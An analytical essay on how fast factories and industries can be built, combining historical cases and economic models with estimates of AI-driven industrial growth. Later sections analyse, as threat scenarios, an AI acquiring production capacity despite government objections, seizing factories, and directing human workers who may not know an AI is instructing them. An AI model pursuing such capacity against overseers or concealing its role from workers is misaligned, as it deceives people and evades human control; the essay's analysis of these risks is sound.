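When engineers plot a project's total cost against its duration, the cost rises slowly for the first months saved, then steeply as the project nears its crash duration, the shortest time in which it can be finished however much is spent.

Suppose a plant normally takes 24 months and can't take less than 12. One simple formula with the right shape, as a share of the plant's normal cost, is

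extra cost of haste = 5% × (24 − T) ÷ (T − 12)

where T is the duration in months. Site managers, rented cranes and interest on loans also cost the owner 1 per cent of the normal cost for every month the project lasts, so finishing early saves some money too.

| Duration, months | Extra cost of haste | Overheads saved | Net change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 4% | −1.5% |
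| 18 | 5% | 6% | −1% |
| 15 | 15% | 9% | +6% |
| 13 | 55% | 11% | +44% |

A 20-month schedule is cheaper here than a 24-month one, but cutting the schedule from 15 months to 13 adds 38 per cent of the plant's normal cost.

Economists measure the steepness of the time-cost curve by its elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in cost for each per cent cut from the duration. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the curves of 29 product innovations in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*. They used managers' estimates to calculate each project's most profitable duration and compared it with the actual duration. A manager's guess about a schedule nobody tried is weak evidence, but there is little alternative because companies almost never run the same project twice at different speeds.

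*Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, 1977) applies the method to twenty projects that set up factories abroad with American technology. Finishing faster cost more there too. The elasticity was higher for large projects, larger firms and technology that no one had yet used commercially. Haste therefore seems to cost most when builders still have a lot to learn. The Manhattan Project fits this pattern, since it committed $500 million to K-25 before the plant's barrier worked.

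### How long ordinary plants take

For *The Facts About Time-To-Build*, Koeva Brooks (2000) collected construction times for new plants from newspaper and trade-journal articles about companies in Compustat, a database of company accounts. In most industries, plants took around two years to build on average. Larger projects generally took no longer than smaller ones, and only 9 per cent of the firms delayed or abandoned their plans.

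Build times also did not change with the business cycle. Companies have more reason to hurry in a boom, but contractors and equipment makers also have more orders to fill, and the two effects may cancel out.

Fernandes and Rigato have a much larger sample of 42,691 completed Indian projects, ranging from steel plants to irrigation canals. The median project took 2.5 years from announcement to completion. The average was about 3.6 years because a minority took much longer, with one in ten taking a decade or more. A project that cost ten times as much took only about 50 per cent longer (10^0.18 ≈ 1.5), so its builders must have spent money more than six times as fast. Large projects evidently give crews more places to work at once.

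Indian companies also had some control over their build times. From 2015 the central bank's audits forced commercial banks to set aside more money for bad loans, which left them with less to lend. Companies that depended on the most affected banks started fewer new projects but finished existing ones sooner, probably because they wanted the income earlier. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to these banks raised the chance of finishing in any given period by 6 per cent. If that applied throughout a 30-month project, it would save less than two months. Koeva Brooks could easily have missed an effect that small.

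Contractors can build faster when a customer pays them to. Between 2003 and 2008, California's transport department awarded some highway contracts by scoring bids on speed as well as price. Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared these with otherwise similar contracts and found that crews finished 30 to 40 per cent faster. The benefit to commuters was greater than the increase in cost. Builders could evidently finish ordinary road contracts much sooner if they had a reason to.

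### When faster is also cheaper

Most oil and gas projects seem to take longer than the time that would minimize their cost. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated the relation between time and cost for 459 oil and gas projects worldwide from 1997 to 2010. On average, finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million. Going faster would have saved money on about 88 per cent of the projects and raised costs on the other 12 per cent.

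Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida find that firms wasted less time when they were larger, had experienced managers or built in politically stable countries, which suggests that much of the estimated $6.3 million saving comes from better organisation. Not every manager could save that much by ordering people to hurry. A bad contractor or a political crisis makes a project both late and expensive, and a faster schedule would not fix either cause.

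Firms that build faster are also worth more. *Speed and Tobin's Q* (Pacheco-De-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung, 2008) examined oil and gas facilities from 1996 to 2005. A firm whose own abilities let it build 5 per cent, or about one month, faster than the industry norm had a market value $214.3 million higher on average. That implies a norm of about 20 months, close to Koeva Brooks's two years.

The gain in value is 34 times the saving in construction cost, though the samples differ. Investors presumably expect a fast builder to earn revenue sooner on both current and future projects. Well-run firms may also build faster and be more valuable for reasons other than speed. The 2008 analysis adjusts for hidden differences between firms, but that is hard to do completely.

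*The right speed and its value* (Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung, 2015), by the same three researchers, revisits the data and concludes that a firm gains from being able to build quickly at low cost, but not simply from beating its competitors. A slow firm that matches a fast one by paying for overtime may lose money. *Fast-mover advantages* (Hawk, Pacheco-de-Almeida and Yeung, 2013), a study of liquefied natural gas around the Atlantic, argues that fast builders can wait to see how a market develops before they start, because rivals are less likely to get there before them.

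For *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield (1988) asked 50 Japanese and 75 American firms how long they took to develop and launch new products and processes. American firms took 6 per cent longer than Japanese firms by the American firms' estimates, and 18 per cent longer by the Japanese firms' estimates. They also spent 10 to 23 per cent more.

In a second sample, of 30 matched pairs of firms, the Japanese advantage came from products based on technology from outside the company. Japanese firms developed these in about 25 per cent less time than products based on their own research, and for about half the money. American firms took almost as long with outside technology as with their own. Japanese firms also devoted 44 per cent of the cost of a new product to tooling, equipment and factories, compared with 23 per cent in the United States. It is not clear that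 this made them faster, but the money went to the stage that delayed wartime aircraft plants for months.

### Twice the effort for half as long

Doubling the spending on some assets does not halve the time needed to build them. Dierickx and Cool (1989) call this "time compression diseconomies" in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. A company that spends a given amount on research every month builds up more know-how than one that spends twice as much each month for half as long. They compare this to a business degree, where students may learn less in one year than in two even if the school doubles everything except time.

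Suppose a team's gain in know-how is

know-how = months × (monthly spending)^0.7

A company that spends 1 a month for ten months produces 10 units. If it spends 2 a month for five months, the total cost is the same but it produces only 8.1 units. To produce 10 units in five months, it must spend 2.7 a month, or 35 per cent more in total. Producing them in two and a half months costs 81 per cent more than the ten-month schedule.

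The exponent is invented, and Dierickx and Cool write that many processes do not show this effect. Pouring concrete on two separate sites at once, for instance, costs about the same per site. An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* gives two reasons for the effect: limits on how much an organisation can absorb at once, and processes with a fixed cycle time.

*The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics that gained experience faster had lower success rates. The penalty was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases. One likely reason is that doctors must wait to learn the outcome of a treatment, so a busy clinic treats many more patients before it can correct a mistake. Factories had related problems. Efficiency at the lathe maker Warner & Swasey fell from 90 to 57 while its workers trained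 nearly 1,000 recruits.

Debugging, the search for faults and ways to fix them, follows a similar pattern. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considers a team with ten possible solutions to a problem, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. The team has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one that works, however it schedules the trials. His formulas give the following averages.

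| Solutions tried at once | Average rounds needed | Average number of trials paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Trying solutions two at a time instead of one at a time saves two rounds on average and adds half a trial. Going from five at a time to all ten at once adds 3.4 trials and saves only a third of a round, or one month if each round takes three months, as in a chip factory.

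Haste costs more when failed trials teach the team something, because a team that tests everything at once can't use the first failure to choose a better second attempt. Scherer's argument also assumes that extra trials do not interfere with each other, but people often get in each other's way. *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression* reports data from the software consultancy QSM in which large teams made more than five times as many defects as small ones on an average project of 100,000 lines, and finished hardly any sooner. Managers may have put large teams on the more difficult projects, so team size probably does not explain all the defects.

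### The steps compared

The table gives the shortest well-documented time for each step in the wartime, Chinese, chip and data-centre cases, excluding showpieces such as the Robert E. Peary. Where a comparison exists, it also gives a slower time for similar work.

| Step | Shortest time | Slower time | What shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 60 hours for most drawings, Leishenshan hospital | 6–13 months including permits, Taiwanese fab | Standard factory-made rooms |
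| Permission | Same day, Huoshenshan hospital | 14–20 months including design, American fab | State-owned builders bypassed the usual permits |
| Levelling a site | 4 days, Huoshenshan | 1–2 months | Many machines on open ground |
| Assembling a ship | 32 days, experienced Liberty yards | 205 days, the same yards' first ships | Prefabrication and repetition |
| Fitting out a data centre | 122 days, Colossus 1 | 16 months from open land, Abilene | An empty factory and processors ordered early |
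| Restarting a moved plant | 7 weeks, Kharkov tractor factory | 18 months, new American aircraft plant | Workers brought the machines with them |
| Building and equipping a car plant | 12 months to first customers, Tesla in Shanghai | 21 months, Tesla in Austin | Nearby suppliers and overlapping design |
| Obtaining a large transformer | About 12 months in 2021 | 128 weeks in 2025 | A shorter queue |
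| Training skilled workers | No reliable figure | 4–5 years, American electrician | Simpler jobs, or workers borrowed from elsewhere |
| Ramp | 8 months, Tesla in Shanghai | 13 months, American aircraft plant | A car already in production elsewhere |
| Processing a wafer | Perhaps 6–8 weeks with priority | 80–120 days, advanced chip | Going to the front of each queue |

Builders cut the time needed for permission, earth-moving and repeated assembly by three quarters or more. Design time fell as much when engineers could adapt something that already existed. Spending more to speed up the work explains only part of these savings. Others came from removing a step or doing it earlier. Officials skipped permits, xAI avoided constructing a building, and the Kharkov workers did not have to wait for new machine tools.

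The time needed to build permanent plants and ramp up to full output fell by about 40 to 50 per cent in the best cases. Money explains little of the difference, since Tesla could spend as freely in Texas as in Shanghai, and TSMC's first Arizona fab took 43 months despite the company's wealth. Experienced crews, suppliers and a proven product helped more. A company can pay for these, but it usually has to start years before it needs them.

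Spending more barely shortened the time it takes to make very large equipment, train skilled people or complete certain physical processes. The first 50,000-ton forging press took more than three years to complete after officials approved it, and Chinese engineers have to monitor a new high-speed railway embankment for at least six months. Extra spending can speed up wafer production, but only for the few batches that get priority.

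### What the records leave out

This evidence includes few failed or very slow projects. Fernandes and Rigato's median of 2.5 years covers only completed projects, which were 40 per cent of the more than 100,000 in the database. Companies had abandoned about 5 per cent, and the status of roughly 30 per cent was unknown. A project that has not opened after twelve years does not count towards the median. Koeva Brooks's low figure for delays has a similar weakness, because newspapers are more likely to report a new factory than a quiet postponement.

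The starting dates also differ, so adding up the times in the table does not give the shortest possible time to build a factory. No single project achieved all of these times, and some are incompatible. Huoshenshan's builders could work that fast partly because the hospital was temporary.

A record time is not the physical minimum. The 32 days at the Liberty yards were the best their managers could regularly achieve with the cranes and sections they had. Engineers can also eliminate slow steps by changing the product. Dierickx and Cool describe how Xerox's large service network protected its copier business, because a rival would have needed years to build one. Canon avoided that step by designing copiers that needed less service.

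## How much of the delay could a far better planner remove?

Some delays in these buildups came from poor decisions and others from physical limits. In 1940, according to Time, Bell's fighter factory in Buffalo had hundreds of new machine tools and about 30 planes on its production line, but only one of the cannon the planes needed. Better planners could have ordered the guns sooner, but a thick steel casting would still have taken longer to cool than a thin one.

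### Thought and matter

Scheduling, forecasting and allocation are mostly mental work. Officials could have shared out steel, copper and aluminium in 1941 much as they did under the Controlled Materials Plan in 1943, because the plan needed no new machinery. They also had to work out what each production goal required, a laborious task that a computer could do in seconds. In spring 1940 the War Department considered adding 800 first-line combat planes. The Air Corps calculated that it would also need 394 more as reserves and replacements, plus 1,792 trainers. Other types brought the total to more than 3,000, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Goals then changed so often that one general spoke of the "mass production of programs".

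Supervising novices is largely mental work too. An AI that watched each recruit and explained the next step could have saved the machinists at Warner & Swasey much of the time they spent teaching, though the recruits would still have needed practice.

Heat treatment, curing, transport and wafer processing take time no matter how good the planner is. The existing stock of machines also limits how many new ones factories can make in a given year. Better design can sometimes avoid a slow step, as when Chinese engineers built viaducts instead of waiting for embankments to settle. But substitutes don't always work, as the Army found with its steel and wooden aircraft.

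A simple example shows how much the physical steps matter. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. The whole trip takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, then

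overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If thinking takes up half of the project, even instant thought only doubles its speed.

The formula holds the amount of physical work constant, but better thinking can also reduce the number of physical steps. In the earlier chip-factory example, engineers who removed 30 per cent of the remaining defects in each three-month round needed five rounds. If better diagnosis let them remove 60 per cent each time, they would need only two. Even with a perfect diagnosis, they would need one three-month round, because the corrected wafers still have to go through the factory.

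### The American aircraft buildup with a better planner

The schedule below is the author's estimate, not a historian's. It follows one new bomber plant like the four that the government built in the Midwest and South. The dates in the middle column count forward from the approximate date of those four plants' construction contracts, using the official history's average times for a new assembly plant.

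The right-hand column rests on these assumptions:

- On 16 May 1940 the planner already knows which bombers the country will need.
- Congress immediately provides the money and offers terms that manufacturers accept, so they sign contracts within a month.
- The planner orders every machine tool on the first day. The tools take 12 months to arrive, the top of the normal range, and workers need three more months to install them and finish a plane.
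- With ample managers and materials, the ramp takes ten months, about as long as at Boeing's experienced Seattle plant.

| Step | Contract date plus average times | With the better planner |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes | 16 May 1940 | 16 May 1940 |
| Construction contracts | About March 1941 | June 1940 |
| First acceptable plane | September 1942 | August 1941 |
| Full output | October 1943 | June 1942 |
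| Total | 41 months | 25 months |

The planner saves 16 months, or about two fifths of the total. Nine of those months come from deciding and signing contracts sooner, four from ordering tools early and three from a quicker ramp.

Much of this saving depends on foresight. Roosevelt did not approve the first of these plants until November 1940, and a planner who could think instantly but not predict the war might have had no reason to order them earlier. If the 25 months start in November, the plants reach full output in December 1942, a saving of ten months instead of 16.

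The estimate is probably too optimistic about design. The first production B-24 dates from June 1941, so a new plant making it that August would have had to copy a design that was still changing. Perfect drawings would not have removed all the delay either. *The Production Record* gives dates for three planes whose design began between July 1940 and January 1941, or just before. The P-47 fighter took 19 months to get from first flight to the 500th delivery, the B-29 took 22, and the A-26 attack bomber took 28.

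An early start also helped less than one might expect at Ford's aircraft-engine plant in Detroit. Ford broke ground before it had a contract, could make some of its own machine tools, and had experienced men from Pratt & Whitney to teach its staff. Time magazine still did not expect production to begin before the following August.

The whole industry could not have saved 16 months, because toolmakers could not have equipped every plant at once. They produced roughly $2.6 billion of tools between the middle of 1940 and the end of 1942, by which time the aircraft industry was largely equipped. If earlier orders and better management had raised their output by a quarter throughout that period, they would have produced the same amount by about the end of August 1942, four months sooner.

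Aircraft deliveries peaked 15 months after the industry was largely equipped. If tool output had been 25 per cent higher, and better management and enough aluminium had cut that lag to ten months, deliveries would have peaked in the middle of 1943 instead of March 1944, saving about nine months out of 46, or a fifth. The 25 per cent figure is a guess. A single favoured plant could clearly gain more from good planning than the industry as a whole.

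People already made some good forecasts. William Knudsen, who oversaw production, warned in 1940 that the first 50,000 planes would take two and a half years, and the industry delivered them in roughly 27 months. Shorter-term schedules were much less accurate. American and British officials agreed on a target of 12,899 planes for the nine months to April 1941, but factories made 6,933.

### Finding ways round the limits

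In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, draws on economics to argue that extra intelligence brings little benefit once something else is scarcer, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics as likely limits. He expects these to hold AI back heavily at first, but he also expects AI to find ways around many of them over time.

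The industrial cases support both parts of this argument. More engineers could not have produced turbine gears for the Liberty ships quickly enough, but the Maritime Commission avoided needing them by choosing an old type of engine. But Amodei does not estimate how long such workarounds would take in manufacturing. His forecasts for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives focus on health, poverty, government and work.

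Human institutions can be as slow as machinery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A far better planner could have prepared the paperwork in minutes, but it would still have needed someone to change the rule or call the meeting before the results were ready.

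Yudkowsky and Soares think that waiting for tests will slow AI much less than most people expect. A better reasoner might find the answer in old data, run many quick tests in parallel or build something that works whichever theory is right. DuPont took this last approach at Hanford when it included spare fuel tubes as a precaution. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AI could think 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, an AI waiting a year for a machine tool could do the equivalent of 10,000 years of human thinking about how to avoid needing it.

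Their historical example, the Human Genome Project, is less impressive. People expected it to take 15 years, and scientists finished two years early, after better methods and equipment let them map most of the genome in the final two years. This shows that clever people can speed up a slow step, but the whole project was only 13 per cent shorter than planned.

### Learning in the world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate inventing a method from turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Electricity, their main example, did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much only after owners rearranged them around production lines,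 and the owners had to learn by experiment how to organise and train workers for the new layout.

They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them make mistakes on real roads. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan accepts that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but expects it will often have to learn this in real conditions.

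This argument seems stronger for learning than for adoption. Most factory owners in the 1890s had working steam engines and no urgent reason to rebuild. American aircraft makers, with the government paying, went from handwork to moving assembly lines in about four years. A planner that controlled its own factories would not have to wait for thousands of owners to change their minds, but it would still have to find out why a particular line kept stopping, as Ford did at Willow Run.

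Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI could have the foresight that the aircraft estimate assumes. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because the outcomes depend so much on chance. If they are right, the 10-month saving is a better estimate than the 16-month one.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the AI's abilities and equipment, and then estimating how long the work would take. Assuming a billion AIs, each no better than the best human experts, would give a cautious estimate even if nobody can predict what a superior mind would think of.

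Engineers have sometimes reasoned successfully about machines that did not exist. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples such as this one. The example also shows that engineers can know a machine is possible without knowing how soon anyone can build it. Much of the delay went to further thinking, which AI could shorten, but engineers also had to build and test engines.

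### Could AI skip human industry?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superior mind might not need machine tools, forging presses or chip factories for long. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of their supplement, they point out that living cells already contain tiny machines. Algae run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes in each cell follow genetic instructions to build proteins, which can help make other materials, such as bone and wood.

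They think evolution is a poor designer because it can make only small changes that are useful at every stage. A deliberate designer could make machines that evolution would never reach, including stronger self-copying ones. They consider designing such machines mainly a problem of thought, and do not expect the testing to take very long. They say their book's argument does not depend on this guess.

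No historical buildup tests the idea of self-copying factories, because people carried out all of them with existing industry. Algae show that a small solar-powered factory can copy itself, but not that anyone could quickly design one to make computers or power stations. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that an AI would need people to do its laboratory work until such machines exist. That would slow the early research, though an AI could hire laboratories or direct robots.

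The messenger RNA vaccine is the closest case in the record. Moderna and government researchers settled its design in two days, but testing took most of a year and deliveries were still rising almost two years later. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, since a vaccine does not copy itself and regulators required human trials. If self-copying machines prove easy to design, wartime factories will be a poor guide to what follows. Otherwise, an AI would have to start with the factories people already have.

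### Getting people to cooperate

A good plan helps little if the planner can't carry it out. Before the war, American military buyers surveyed some 20,000 industrial plants and earmarked about half for conversion to arms production. But the law required competitive bidding, so they could not place orders according to the plan. By the time Congress allowed negotiated contracts in July 1940, most of the allocations were out of date, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

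Once the government had money and authority, it could do far more. It paid almost 90 per cent of the cost of expanding and converting aircraft plants, stopped car production and kept key technicians out of the draft. Stalin could order whole factories moved by train. Companies such as Tesla and xAI had no such powers, but they had willing suppliers and either helpful officials or a regulator that did not stop them.

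The British and French orders of 1938 to 1940 are probably the best guide to what an outsider could achieve through purchases. Britain and France had no authority over American factories, but by February 1941 they had committed $123 million to expanding American aircraft plants and speeding up production. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines.

They still depended on the American government. Congress banned arms sales to countries at war until November 1939, and then required buyers to pay cash and collect the goods themselves. Another law prevented Britain from borrowing because it had defaulted on its debts from the First World War. By the end of 1940 Britain was running out of money, and Congress had to authorise aid. An AI with plenty of money could place similar orders, but a government that noticed and objected could block them.

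Persuasion would work best where both sides stood to gain. In June 1940 a clever negotiator might have drafted the tax terms that later made aircraft manufacturers more willing to sign contracts. But Roosevelt and the armed services already supported the change and still had to wait for Congress. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, that would not rule out an advantage in the many ordinary business deals that benefit both sides.

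Whoever seizes a factory gets its buildings and machines, but not necessarily the people who know how to run them. When the American government seized aircraft plants during labour disputes, the Army had to take responsibility for running them, which it was generally reluctant to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because much of what the workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable, or that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn it by trial and error.

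Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough to work alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread around the world and each needs someone nearby to do the jobs robots can't. He accepts that an AI could in theory direct workers through cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace them, but he hopes people would refuse. Many might accept if the job paid well, especially if they didn't know an AI was giving the instructions.

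## How fast could industry grow if machines did all the work?

If AI and robots could do every job in industry, factories could make their own workers. Growth would then depend on how quickly industry could use its machines, buildings and power stations to build more of them. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar doubling time for the whole economy in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Both estimates start from machines that can already do the work, so neither forecasts when they will exist.

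### Forethought's calculations

In their Forethought estimate, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar start with a stage in which AI directs human workers, watching them through phone cameras and advising each one as they work. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains.

| Source of gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most workers perform like the best | about 2-fold | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
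| Most firms perform like the best | about 3-fold | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2-fold | A guess |

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. A forum version of the Forethought note expects this gain within a few years.

A tenfold increase looks too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two gains overlap. Ten times the output would also need far more steel, power and machinery. Soviet engineering plants raised output per worker about 2.5-fold between 1940 and 1942, and much of that came from longer hours. Binder is far more cautious about management. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between good and average plants, which would add roughly 12 per cent to a typical factory's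 output.

For the next stage, when robots replace the workers, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would need about two years to add as much value as those assets are worth. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, reducing the doubling time to a year or less. They treat construction time as a small correction because determined builders can finish a factory in under a year.

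Their other method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Construction matters much more here. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, owners need a second factory within the year, and the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then halve it, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's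 price.

The main text's final estimate is about a year, but the appendix's is "a few years". The longer estimate seems safer because the first method counts only capital inside manufacturing and leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that factories depend on.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would then take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. The total time would never exceed six years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …), and after a little over five and a half years the robots would double about every three weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper limit on speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers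 in days, and rats in about six weeks.

This acceleration assumes that no step in production has a minimum duration, and it depends heavily on the learning curve. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed only about half of the wartime fall in costs to experience. If the same were true of robots, each speed-up would take about twice as many doublings.

### Growth rates from input–output tables

Binder's calculation includes the mines and power stations. It uses input–output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. For example, the entries for aluminium smelting show how much electricity and ore smelters used in a year. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Companion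 tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy could sustain if it reinvested everything. With a single product, the rule is

growth rate = (output − materials used up − replacements for worn-out capital) ÷ capital

Suppose an industry has $70 of capital and makes $100 of goods a year. It uses $50 of those goods as materials and spends $7 on replacing worn-out capital. Reinvesting the remaining $43 adds 61 per cent to its capital each year, so its capital doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.1 years. These figures are invented, but they give the same answer as the full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

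With many products, the same balance must hold for each, because extra steel cannot make up for missing electricity. Von Neumann's method finds the mix of industries in which everything grows at the same rate and nothing is left over. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1 per cent of output today to 17 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to nearly 20 per cent.

The table gives Binder's results as doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

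| Assumption added | Today's working hours | Around the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots ($30,000 each) and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment waits a month before use, and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

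If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the doubling time at today's hours would lengthen to only about two years. Energy matters more. Binder calculates that growing the economy to four times its size would use up most of the world's oil, and that switching to solar or nuclear power at the costs expected in 2030 would slow growth considerably.

Some industries have grown this fast before, as American aircraft production did during the war. But the aircraft companies drew workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy can't do. The forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. That seems right, since the tables measure what existing production methods allow if everything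 else goes well.

### Why the first doubling takes about four years

The annual doubling applies to an economy that already has the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth. Compared with that mix, today's economy has too few machine makers and too many shops, offices and houses.

A hypothetical country has 100 power stations. Consumers use 88 of them, and the other 12 run 12 factories. Each factory can make one new factory or one new power station a year, and each new factory needs its own power station. Half of the output must therefore be power stations, so the number of factories grows at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The country reaches 200 power stations after about four and a half years, and 400 only two years later. The number of factories grows at the same rate throughout, but at first they are too small a part of the economy to affect the total much.

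Binder models the real transition with 71 broad industries and finds that electricity generation could double in about four years and again in another two. Machinery and metals grow faster because they start small, whereas electricity is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Converting existing buildings saves a few months at most in his model, because most are still in use and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing. Conversion helped produce particular goods quickly in wartime, but it helps much less when the whole economy has to expand.

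The model includes a construction lag, which is the wait between spending resources on a plant and getting output from it. With no lag and round-the-clock work, electricity generation doubles in 2.4 years. Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, which raises the doubling time to about four years. With a one-year lag, the doubling time is 5.6 years.

### Six months to build a factory

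Binder treats about six months as current best practice for building a large factory, and cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which was built in 168 days. But those were working days, and production started almost ten months after ground-breaking. Few plants on record have started production that quickly, and ordinary ones took around two years.

The mistake matters less than it might seem. As Binder points out, builders use materials gradually, so the average wait is only about half the construction time. A half-year lag therefore allows for about a year of construction, which is enough time to build Tesla's plant.

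Binder's transition estimate leaves out the ramp. If output rises steadily during the ramp, about half of that time also counts as waiting. The last two rows below roughly extend his results, using construction and ramp times from the record.

| Case | Average wait | First doubling of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 2.4 years |
| Binder's half-year lag | 6 months | 4.1 years |
| Tesla in Shanghai: 10 months to production, 8 to planned output | 9 months | about 5 years |
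| New American aircraft plant: 18 months, then 13 | 15 to 16 months | about 6.5 years |

These extensions probably overstate the delay somewhat, because machines arrive late in construction and so sit idle for less time than the building does. Robots could also shorten construction by working through the night. But the estimates assume that builders can get equipment when they need it, and in the first years they often could not.

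The third essay in *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds commissioning time for industries such as metals and chips, but deliberately leaves out order queues. It counts a large transformer as three months of manufacturing, though American buyers have recently waited more than two years. Leaving out queues is reasonable for long-run growth, since an economy with enough transformer factories would have none, but it is less reasonable for the first doubling. Binder's transition model limits each industry to its existing capacity, but its industries are too broad to distinguish a shortage of large transformers from a general shortage of electrical equipment.

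### Chips, missing tasks and unwilling firms

Advanced chips raise the same problem. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production could become the main constraint, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder, posting as djbinder, doubted this because chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. He conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector and said he would look into it.

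Whether chip supply would limit growth depends on how much computing a machine worker needs. Binder assumes that one server with eight AI processors can replace about 130 people, based on a middle estimate of the human brain's computing power. Replacing America's roughly 160 million workers would then take about 10 million processors, which the industry could probably supply. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. If each worker needs a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, the country would need about a billion processors, and chip factories take years to build and reach full production.

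Some tasks may also be hard to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these "weak links". They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower, even if machines had improved just as fast. Binder replies that people can move to whatever work remains. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

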